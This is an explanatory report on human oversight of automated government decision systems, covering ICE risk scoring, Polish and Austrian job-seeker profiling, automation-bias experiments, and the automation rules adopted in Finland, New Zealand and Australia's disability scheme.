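ICE was still using the assessment when the Inspector General returned to it in a June 2024 report. The agency had not completed one for 33% of the people it detained, according to HSToday, and no office had overseen the process since January 2017. This time the Inspector General also examined releases that went against the tool. ICE had released 3% of the people the tool recommended detaining, including 328 rated a high danger and 11,608 rated a high flight risk. The flight-risk figure is hard to interpret because, if the 2015 scoring still applied, many of those people may have scored highly only for having entered after January 2014.

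In August 2025 ICE told a court that it had moved a man between New York jails because of his risk classification, so it was still classifying detainees then. The agency has also used a newer machine-learning model, the Hurricane Score, to estimate how likely people released under electronic monitoring are to abscond. Officers can consider the estimate when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

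Changes in the law have since reduced the number of cases in which the assessment can affect detention. The Laken Riley Act of January 2025 requires ICE to detain people who are in the country unlawfully and have been charged with theft, burglary or certain other crimes, even without a conviction. In July 2025 ICE adopted the position that nobody who had entered without inspection was eligible for bond, however long ago they had arrived. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose rulings bind immigration judges, agreed in September. Many federal district judges rejected that interpretation, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted it in February 2026. Where it applies, ICE must detain Victor without bond because he entered without inspection in 2005, even if his risk score is low and a supervisor favors release.

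## What reviewers do with a computer's advice: override records and experiments

During the software's first 17 months, ICE supervisors overrode about 22% of its recommendations. Counsellors in Polish job centres could also change their software's output, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Records like these come from real casework, but they rarely show which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how often they reject it, though participants seldom have a full caseload or a manager to answer to.

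### How Poland profiled unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The labour ministry wanted uniform rules for sharing out scarce support, such as training and business grants. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe the procedure. Suppose that Marek, an invented warehouse worker, registers after losing his job and his flat:

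1. The software takes eight answers from his record, including his age, sex, education and time out of work.
2. A counsellor interviews him and picks the other 16 answers from fixed lists. Marek can't see the lists, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide them in case people tailored their answers.
3. The software converts the answers into points and assigns a profile.
4. The counsellor accepts the profile or changes it.

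According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 2% to 5% of people received the first profile, which was for those who could find work fairly quickly. About two-thirds received the second, which gave them access to the widest range of help. About 30% received the third, and most of them got no support because job centres hardly ever ran the special programmes reserved for them.

### Why counsellors seldom changed a profile

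Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. These figures are consistent because, at that rate, a counsellor who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, would have changed one or two profiles.

Counsellors could accept the profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

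The written justification can't fully explain this, because ICE required one too and its supervisors overrode the software far more often. Polish staff rarely overrode the software even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research on oversight had concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on what staff do. The reasons Polish counsellors gave fit this account better than automation bias does, since a counsellor may see that a profile is wrong and still leave it unchanged.

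### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The figure of 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose the answers that produced the profile. When a counsellor asks Marek what makes it hard to find work, he says that he has no address, but homelessness is not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" in such cases. Another questioned the person further until a listed problem, such as poor health, came up. Neither choice would appear in the records as an override. A third approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score.

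In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. These workarounds didn't necessarily help the unemployed person. Marek couldn't see which answer the counsellor had ticked, and the third profile would have excluded him from most of the help he needed. Overrides could also be unfavourable, since the ministry's training materials told counsellors they could change a profile when a person's attitude didn't match the answers. A higher override rate might therefore have meant that counsellors were correcting more errors or disbelieving more people.

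### The Polish constitutional ruling

The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to them in court. Poland's human rights commissioner then challenged the profiling law. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that left the details of profiling to a ministerial regulation. As AlgorithmWatch explains, parliament should have specified in the statute what data the tool could use.

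The commissioner had also objected that unemployed people had no separate appeal against their profile, but the Constitutional Tribunal found this constitutional. It gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed, and a document from the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, confirms that the regulation would cease to apply on 15 June 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the government's decision to abandon profiling mainly to the ruling and to the evaluation in job centres. The ruling did not concern how counsellors reviewed profiles, so parliament could have put the same questions into a statute and left the override procedure as it was.

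### Austria's dispute over the last word

Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a similar tool called AMAS. It estimated each job seeker's chance of working a given number of days within a future period, using characteristics such as age, gender, health, care duties and previous career. AMAS used this estimate to sort people into groups with high, medium or low prospects, and the AMS planned to give the most support to the medium group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90% to 95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training.

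The AMS began a pilot in late 2018 and planned to make the tool compulsory from January 2021. It maintained that AMAS only informed its advisers, who had the last word. They also knew things that the model ignored, including a job seeker's motivation, debts and housing. The data protection authority nevertheless banned the tool in August 2020, and the courts then took five years to decide whether the advisers' role kept it outside Article 22 of the GDPR:

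| Date | Body | View of the advisers' role |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but some decisions could still rest on the score alone |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Article 22 did not apply, because advisers made the final decision |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | The last word was not enough if the score was decisive |
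| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | The score was not decisive, because advisers had a substantive role |

In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, ruled that the test was whether the score decisively determined which group a person entered. It took this test from the SCHUFA judgment, issued two weeks earlier, and applied it even though the AMS both calculated the score and made the decision. The judges accepted that training and guidelines might stop advisers from relying exclusively on the score, but said that a score could be decisive even when it was not the only consideration. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much it counted.

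On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court relied on several features of the system. Advisers always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their prospects, received an explanation of the score, and could ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were allowed, and sometimes required, to depart from the score. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and job seekers could complain to an ombudsman in each office.

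The AMS also tracked how often advisers changed the score, so that managers could intervene if someone routinely accepted it. The Polish software recorded counsellors' changes too, but knowing this discouraged them from making any. Such records can therefore encourage or discourage independent judgment, depending on how managers use them.

The Austrian arrangements were better than the Polish ones, but they describe how advisers were supposed to work. The AMS could have tested whether the score was decisive by comparing people just above and below a boundary. Suppose the score assigns people with less than a 25% chance of employment to the low group. People with chances of 24% and 26% are almost identical, so independent advisers should put similar shares of each in that group. If advisers put 95% of the people at 24% in the low group but only 5% of those at 26%, they are following the score,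 even if they hold long interviews.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete its data and development work for AMAS, worth about €2.5 million, in autumn 2020 and will not revive the project despite the ruling. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, although the AMS no longer has the tool. Eurofound adds that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

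### Dutch experiments on automation bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that the same prediction came from a human expert.

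The second and third experiments also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They varied whether the unfavourable prediction concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
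| 904 members of the public | No | Yes, whoever gave the advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The evidence of selective adherence came from the public, not the civil servants. The researchers suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade with time, and officials in countries without such a scandal might not have it.

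The results don't show that officials check a computer's advice well. If 60% of participants followed a doubtful prediction from the algorithm and 60% followed it from the expert, the experiment would show no automation bias, even though most people in both groups ignored the warning signs. Each participant also made only one decision, about an invented teacher. A caseworker who has seen the software get 500 cases right may check the next recommendation less carefully.

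### Whether overseers correct discrimination

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a discriminatory system, and others used one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

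Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

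This finding probably applies to benefits work in one important respect. As with Amsterdam's Smart Check, a person who sees one recommendation at a time can't easily tell that the system treats a group unfairly. If software rejects a woman with a gap in her employment history, the decision may look reasonable until someone checks how it treats similar men. The motives may differ, since a benefits officer has no company profit to protect, though a savings target could have a similar effect.

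### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool shows them a risk score. For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show wrong scores, which gave researchers a rare chance to study wrong advice in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

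The workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. This selectivity is stronger evidence of useful oversight than a high override rate.

The Allegheny call workers could compare the score with the allegation they had just heard. An IPIC caseworker whose records contain the same mistake as the software has no independent information to check the software against. The Allegheny result also concerns errors in individual scores, so it doesn't show that call workers would notice a tool that slightly overestimated the risk for every poor family.

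### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2022), who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people have not shown they can provide the oversight these policies require. Officials follow bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell the two apart. The policies still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the result. Green concludes that such rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

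Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, take up this argument and compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI made decisions together. On average, the two did worse together than the better of them did alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, and when the AI was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

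That inference goes too far. Suppose that caseworkers alone decide 70% of claims correctly, the software alone 90%, and caseworkers using the software 85%. The combination is five points worse than the software alone, so it would count as a loss in the review, but claimants still get better decisions than they did from caseworkers alone. The comparison does weaken the case for keeping a reviewer solely to improve accuracy, since the reviewer makes the results worse here. It doesn't settle whether someone should be able to hear a claimant's explanation or answer for the decision.

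The Allegheny result also gives some reason to doubt Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Even in Michigan, 44% of fraud findings were wrong when staff had some part in them, compared with 85% when they had none, though the cases may have differed. His second claim, about false reassurance, has more support. Poland's ministry presented profiling as advisory and gave staff the final say, but the software, short interviews and fear of supervisors discouraged them from using that power.

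Johann Laux (2023) accepts much of the evidence on human fallibility but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should design oversight to assume that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit and check officials in other roles. Baum and Laux add that one person may have to both contribute to a decision and oversee the process that produces it. A caseworker who signs refusals all day is badly placed to judge whether the whole system refuses too many people, so an agency might give that task to someone else.

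Green accepts a human role in decisions, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review and approve that justification. This goes further than Canada's impact assessments, which departments largely score themselves. But an agency may have to run a pilot to get the evidence, as Amsterdam did, and the people in the pilot bear the risk.

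### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before the software shows its recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this online with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose an ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, and the AI sometimes gave wrong advice. Some had to decide first and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation with each recommendation.

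The designs did not eliminate the problem, and participants liked the most effective ones least. They also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. Choosing a substitute for rice takes much less time than reading a disability claim, so the experiment supports the principle but gives little indication of how much time the designs would add to casework.

Recording a caseworker's first answer also shows when the software's advice changed their mind. If a caseworker first marks 20 claims as payable and refuses 15 of them after seeing the software's output, an auditor can check those 15. Canada's immigration department goes further and never shows officers its software's analysis, which prevents them from copying it but also from questioning it. Neither arrangement would have helped much in Poland, where a counsellor with four minutes for an interview had little time to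 form an independent view.

### Seeded test cases

An agency can also mix cases with known wrong recommendations into the normal work and count how many of these errors reviewers catch. This is useful because people become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

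Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested exposure to errors more directly. Their 24 participants controlled a simulated industrial process with the help of fault-diagnosis software. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the problem completely.

Both experiments took place in settings very different from a benefits office. But even if seeded cases didn't improve caseworkers' performance, an agency could use them to measure it. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the agency has reason to suspect that they miss about 40% of similar real errors. The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones, since a reviewer who spots a misspelled name may still miss averaged income. The agency would also need to use closed or invented files, so that no one loses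 a benefit because of a missed error.

### Reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

Asking staff for reasons only when they reject a recommendation makes accepting it easier. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that difference, but the best evidence for doing so is indirect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people performed simulated flight tasks with an imperfect computer aid. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that automation bias causes.

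Polish counsellors had to give reasons for changing a profile, but not for accepting a wrong one. This difference is important. However, a rule requiring reasons for both could still fail if managers only read the reasons for changes, or if staff could insert a standard paragraph, such as the one the Home Office's tool for reviewing GPS tags drafted for its users.

Recorded reasons also allow someone to check the human part of a decision later. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and choose whom to put forward to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies over five years. For mid-salary jobs, women's chance of reaching the shortlist was about 79% of men's. Staff had kept no record of why they chose or rejected anyone, and the supplier would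 not disclose how its platform matched candidates. The auditor could therefore measure the gap but not how much of it came from the software or the staff.

### Training and smaller caseloads

Regulators and courts often rely on training. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends it along with explainable decisions and clear screens, and the Austrian court counted the advisers' training in the AMS's favour. But Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research mostly on aviation and industrial control, concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which affected experts as well as beginners. Telling staff to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough, though practice with real failures may do more.

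The same review found that people monitored automation less well when other tasks competed for their attention. This supports smaller caseloads, as do the reasons Polish counsellors gave. But this evidence doesn't show how small a caseload must be, or whether counsellors with more time would have corrected the right profiles. Caseloads varied between Polish job centres, so the ministry could have compared override rates in busy and quiet offices and asked experienced counsellors to re-examine a sample of files from each. If staff in the quiet offices had corrected more wrong profiles without changing more correct ones, the ministry would have known what extra counsellors could achieve.

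## Putting responsibility into statute: Finland, New Zealand and Australia's disability scheme

Experiments and override records give little reason to rely on the caseworker who handles a decision last. Legislation can also make the people who design a system and approve its use responsible. Finland did this in 2023 for all its public authorities. New Zealand's benefits ministry wrote its own standard and then sought a broad legal power to automate decisions. In August 2026, Australia allowed computers to make some judgments in its disability scheme, over the objections of a former human rights commissioner.

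### Finland's missing official

The Finnish government's 2019 bill on personal data in immigration matters would have allowed automated decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, objected. Under section 118 of the constitution, civil servants are responsible for the lawfulness of their own official acts. Someone harmed by an unlawful act can seek the official's punishment as well as compensation. If software refuses a residence permit, it is hard to say whose act the refusal was. The same year, an ombudsman criticised the tax authority's automated decisions, partly because nobody could hold an official liable for them.

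The government responded with general legislation instead of a separate rule for each agency. It sent a bill to parliament in September 2022, according to the legal researcher Hirvonen (2023). Parliament approved it in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May as new chapters of the Administrative Procedure Act and the Public Information Management Act. The pension insurer Varma explains in its guide *Automated decision-making* that agencies had 18 months to bring existing systems into line. The legislation also gives agencies the statutory authorization they need under Article 22 of the GDPR.

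### One application under the Finnish rules

Suppose Elina, a student in Oulu, applies for a student benefit. Under a simplified version of the rules, she qualifies if she is enrolled, earns less than a set amount and has passed enough courses. If she has passed too few, she can still qualify by showing a good reason.

1. Before using the software, the agency works out which questions need case-by-case judgment. Enrolment, income and course credits don't, because registers hold the answers. Whether an illness excuses missing credits does.
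2. Staff turn the first group of questions into business rules. Hirvonen notes that the legislation covers only rule-based automation, so a model trained on past applications could not decide Elina's.
3. The agency makes a formal decision to deploy the software for this type of case. Finnish Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains that each type needs its own decision, which sets out the grounds for automation and the laws that apply.
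4. If Elina has enough credits, the software can grant the benefit. If she has too few and sends a doctor's letter, it passes her file to a caseworker.
5. If the software refuses her, the agency must tell her that it decided automatically and how to request an administrative review, in which a person reconsiders the refusal.

The third step is the main answer to the problem of liability. No official decides Elina's application, but officials wrote and approved the procedure that does, and they can be liable for those official acts. If Australia had had the same rule in 2015, someone would have had to approve a document naming the legislation that permitted income averaging. Officials willing to mislead ministers might have approved it anyway, but claimants and tribunals could have compared the document with the statute.

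Liability could still be hard to enforce when one team writes the rules, another tests them and a manager approves the result. The second weakness is in the first step, because the software can refer only the complications the agency foresaw. If the application form has no place for Elina to mention her illness, the software will refuse her for having too few credits.

The rules also leave out software that assists an official. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), for example, does not count a system that drafts a decision for an officer to check as automated decision-making under the Act. The case would therefore fall outside the Finnish safeguards even if the officer approved the draft without checking it. After the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 might still apply if the draft was decisive, but Elina would have to find out how the officer had used it.

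### How Finnish agencies have applied the rules

The transport and communications agency, Traficom, sends a matter to an official if anything in it needs separate investigation. It does not use learning AI in automated decisions. PRH has published its deployment decisions, so outsiders can see which procedures it has automated and on what conditions.

Finnish Customs uses software to accept or reject some requests, and to close a matter when the customer misses a deadline. It does not automate sanctions, which Michigan did. Customs sends some suitable cases to staff, chosen partly at random and partly by risk. Like the sample in Canada's visa system, these checks can find mistakes that nobody has complained about.

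Such checks partly answer a criticism by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki, who read every statement submitted while the government was drafting the legislation and concluded that the reform appeared to overlook ordinary citizens. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, which reports their study, says digital administration turns individuals into "quality controllers". Elina's right to a review helps only if she notices the mistake and objects. If the agency checks random cases itself, it takes back part of that work.

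### New Zealand's case for a broad power

In July 2023, New Zealand's Parliament gave the Ministry of Social Development clear authority to automate decisions, but only on the treatment of some child support payments. The ministry was already automating much more, using software to grant the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people heat their homes, and to run several reviews that involved discretion. A 2026 bill proposed widening the authority.

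The New Zealand Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement* gives the official reasoning and compares three options. The ministry rejected leaving the law as it was, because its automation would continue without clear authority. It also argued against removing the automation, since processing the Winter Energy Payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. It recommended a general power to automate decisions across all its work, with safeguards.

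The staffing estimate is persuasive for that payment. More than 900,000 people receive it, so 600 staff would spend about 13 minutes on each. Anyone on a qualifying benefit or pension gets the payment, so staff review would seldom change the outcome. But the proposed power also covers decisions where a person's judgment could change the outcome, and the example is weak support for including those.

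In medical reviews, the software sends a client a request for a new medical certificate and stops the payment if none arrives in time, unless the client contacts the ministry with a good reason. Staff can extend the deadline. The ministry acknowledges that some disabled people may struggle to respond in time, and someone too ill to get a certificate may also be too ill to ask for an extension. HMRC's revised Child Benefit checks begin in a similar way, but staff look at payroll records first.

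The ministry consulted benefit advocates, who were concerned that clients would no longer be able to deal with a person by telephone or face to face. It promised to keep those options. It did not consult Māori specifically about the proposals, although they are overrepresented among benefit recipients. It conceded that treating all clients alike might not satisfy the Treaty of Waitangi principles of active protection and equity. The ministry blacked out much of its legal analysis before publication, citing legal privilege, so the public can't see how serious it considered the legal risk in the discretionary decisions it had already automated.

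### What the ministry's Standard requires

New Zealand's 2023 legislation requires the Ministry of Social Development to have an approved standard for automated decisions and follow it. The ministry's *Automated Decision-Making Standard*, revised in 2026, applies when software decides someone's entitlement or obligations without substantial human involvement. Unlike the Finnish legislation, it allows machine learning as well as business rules, though complex algorithms must go through a separate development process.

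Each automated process has a "Business Owner", the person accountable for it at any given time. The ministry must tell everyone affected what the outcome was, who is accountable for it, how automation produced it and how to challenge it. If the ministry withholds part of the explanation, for example to prevent fraud, it must say what it left out and why.

People must review challenged decisions, with the power to correct them and to look beyond the automated part of the process. Suppose the software stops Hana's benefit because it has no medical certificate on file. The reviewer must be able to ask whether she sent one to the wrong office or was in hospital when the request arrived. South Africa's tribunal could not receive such evidence.

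The Standard is weaker on what happens before anyone complains. If staff find a legal risk in automating a discretionary decision, the Business Owner may accept the risk instead of removing it. If monitoring finds a fault, the ministry must correct it "as soon as practicable" or bring people into the process, but it may keep the system running in the meantime if the Business Owner accepts the risks. The Australian department that knew its job seeker cancellations might be unlawful took ten months to pause them, and it could have met this requirement for most of that time.

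The remedy for bias has a similar weakness. If the ministry can't sufficiently reduce bias, it must add substantial human involvement. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the Standard no longer applies. Adding a reviewer could therefore remove the client's right to an explanation under the Standard and, as the European Commission's experiment suggests, leave the bias in place.

The ministry writes the Standard itself, and its chief executive can approve exceptions. Finland put its main conditions in legislation, so an agency there can't relax them unless parliament changes the law.

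### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A bill introduced in 2026 to restrain the scheme's cost also allowed the agency that runs it to automate decisions. The power extends to an "evaluative determination", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind.

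Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how this works. Suppose that Priya, an invented participant, claims the cost of a shower stool:

1. The agency's chief executive arranges in writing for software to decide claims of this kind, and the agency publishes which provisions of the Act the arrangement covers.
2. If the decision involves an evaluative determination, the chief executive also issues a "standard operating procedure instrument". It lists circumstances in which the answer must always be yes or always be no. For example, the answer might always be yes if an item is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan.
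3. The circumstances must be objective enough for software to detect. If Priya's claim matches none of them, the software sends it to a person.
4. If the claim matches, the software decides it, and the law treats the decision as the chief executive's own.

The definition sounds broader than its first uses. The bill listed only four sections for automation, three on claims and payments and one on grouping supports in older plans. Before the agency can pay a claim, the law requires the chief executive to be "satisfied" that the right person submitted it, on the right form and in time. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, but checking these conditions takes little judgment. According to the memorandum, the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, which staff could not process by hand.

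However, the responsible minister can add any other provision of the Act, subject to Parliament's veto. If the provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must consider it appropriate to automate, but the bill doesn't define "appropriate". The government is already considering automated checks of applicants' age and residence. It has not decided how far to automate the new method of planning participants' support.

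The memorandum also describes safeguards. The agency must publish each instrument seven days before the chief executive makes it, which the government added as a requirement after a parliamentary inquiry. If the law already entitles Priya to a notice of the decision, the notice must state that a computer made the decision. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the software does only what the law permits, and must report each year on the kinds of automated action that were wrong.

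Failing to take those steps, or to mention the computer in a notice, does not make a decision invalid. The government argued that uncertainty over thousands of decisions a day could disrupt payments to people who need support. That concern is reasonable, but the rule means that Priya would have to show that something was wrong with the refusal itself to overturn it. Proving that nobody had tested the software would not be enough.

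### Santow's criticism and the government's reply

Edward Santow, Australia's human rights commissioner from 2016 to 2021, and two colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney made the most detailed case against these provisions in a submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). They wrote that they knew of no earlier Australian law expressly allowing computers to exercise discretion. By 2024, 46 provisions in various Acts already let computers make decisions.

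In their example, software can check whether someone is in a database of citizens as well as a person can, but it is much less suited to deciding whether that citizen is at risk of poverty, which can depend on unusual circumstances that fixed categories leave out. They wanted Parliament to generally prohibit automated discretion, except in decisions that clearly benefit the person. Canada's visa software follows a similar principle.

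The government replied that a person would still decide discretionary questions, because the instrument can cover only objective circumstances. That answers part of the criticism, but an objective circumstance may not be the only one that matters. From December 2026, participants must submit claims within 90 days of receiving support. If Priya submits hers on day 95 because she was in hospital, the software can establish objectively that it is late. Whether a person learns about her hospital stay depends on whether the instrument requires the software to refer late claims to someone.

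The other main dispute is over who can correct automated decisions. Under the new power, only the chief executive can override one, and cannot delegate that task. The government presented this as the highest level of accountability. Brennan and colleagues expected it to create a bottleneck. If the software got one claim in a thousand wrong, the chief executive would face about 660 errors a day. They also pointed out that the chief executive has no duty to consider a request for an override.

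In a June article for the University of Technology Sydney (2026), Santow and Sacher wrote that the bill removed regular internal review of automated decisions. That appears to overstate the problem. According to the memorandum, existing rights to internal review and to an appeal on the merits continue, and the ban on delegation covers only the powers over automation. The submission had more cautiously described the loss of internal review as an apparent effect that needed clarification. But the bill did not create a right of review where the Act gives none, and in such a case Priya would depend on the chief executive's willingness to act.

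The new planning method may matter more than the claims software. Brennan and colleagues cite press reports that assessors will interview participants using a tool called I-CAN but will not be able to change the funding plan it generates. They could only request another assessment with different answers. A tribunal might also be able only to order a new assessment. This would closely resemble the aged care system, where an opposition bill seeks to restore assessors' power to override.

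An agency spokesperson said I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. If the government treats I-CAN as a tool that only assists an official, the new safeguards may not cover it, since such tools generally need no statutory authority, according to the memorandum. Participants could then have weaker protection when software sets their annual budget than when it rejects a claim for a shower stool.

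The health minister, Mark Butler, said the lessons of Robodebt were "front of mind" and that humans would always be "in the loop" for important decisions, according to CathNews. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The opposition Coalition supported it. The Senate had made 63 amendments, but none that independents or advocates wanted, according to abilityNEWS's *Parliament passed the NDIS changes. It hasn’t resolved what these are* (2026).

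The Australian Department of Health's summary of the Senate's amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no changes to the automation provisions. One amendment guards against a repeat of Robodebt by requiring the agency to tell participants that it believes they owe a debt and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

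The power to automate took effect on 27 August. *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group People with Disability Australia (PWDA), notes that the agency has not yet decided how some of the systems will work. The new planning method starts in April 2027. The government has promised participants a report explaining how the assessment produced their budget.

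### When the decision is wrong

The three designs give different answers when someone asks who must explain a wrong decision and who can change it:

| Design | Who must explain | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's legislation | The agency, which must also disclose that it decided automatically | A person, on administrative review |
| New Zealand's Standard | The ministry, which must tell the client who is accountable | A human reviewer, who can look beyond the automated step |
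| Australia's disability scheme | The agency, which must disclose the computer's role only if a notice is already due | The chief executive by override, or a reviewer or tribunal where review rights exist |

New Zealand's Standard gives the most help to a person affected by a single mistake, because it requires an accountable person and a reviewer with wide powers. The Australian override could work better when one faulty rule affects thousands of people, because the chief executive can replace the decisions without waiting for each person to complain, and can backdate the correction to the original date. Finland offers the clearest protection before a mistake happens, since officials must justify each type of automated decision in writing and exclude questions that need individual judgment.

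### Australia's planned federal framework

Brennan and colleagues argued that Parliament should set such safeguards once, for all federal agencies, as the Robodebt royal commission had suggested. The Australian Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 and published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, in August 2025.

The Australian government announced on 20 July 2026 that it would develop a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government's announcement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, puts the Attorney-General in charge and mentions fairness, accuracy and transparency. It does not set a date, commit the government to legislation or specify who would have to explain or correct a decision. Parliament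 passed separate rules for the disability scheme a month later.

Carney argues that the reforms since Robodebt better protect individual rights and have some untested potential to guard against system-wide harm, but do little about the deeper causes. A general framework could at least stop each agency from choosing its own safeguards. It would need to cover tools such as I-CAN regardless of what agencies call them, because otherwise the most consequential calculations could fall outside it.

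A narrower duty starts sooner, on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must begin describing their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. Priya could learn from such a policy that an agency uses software to decide claims, but she would still need the agency to explain why it rejected hers.
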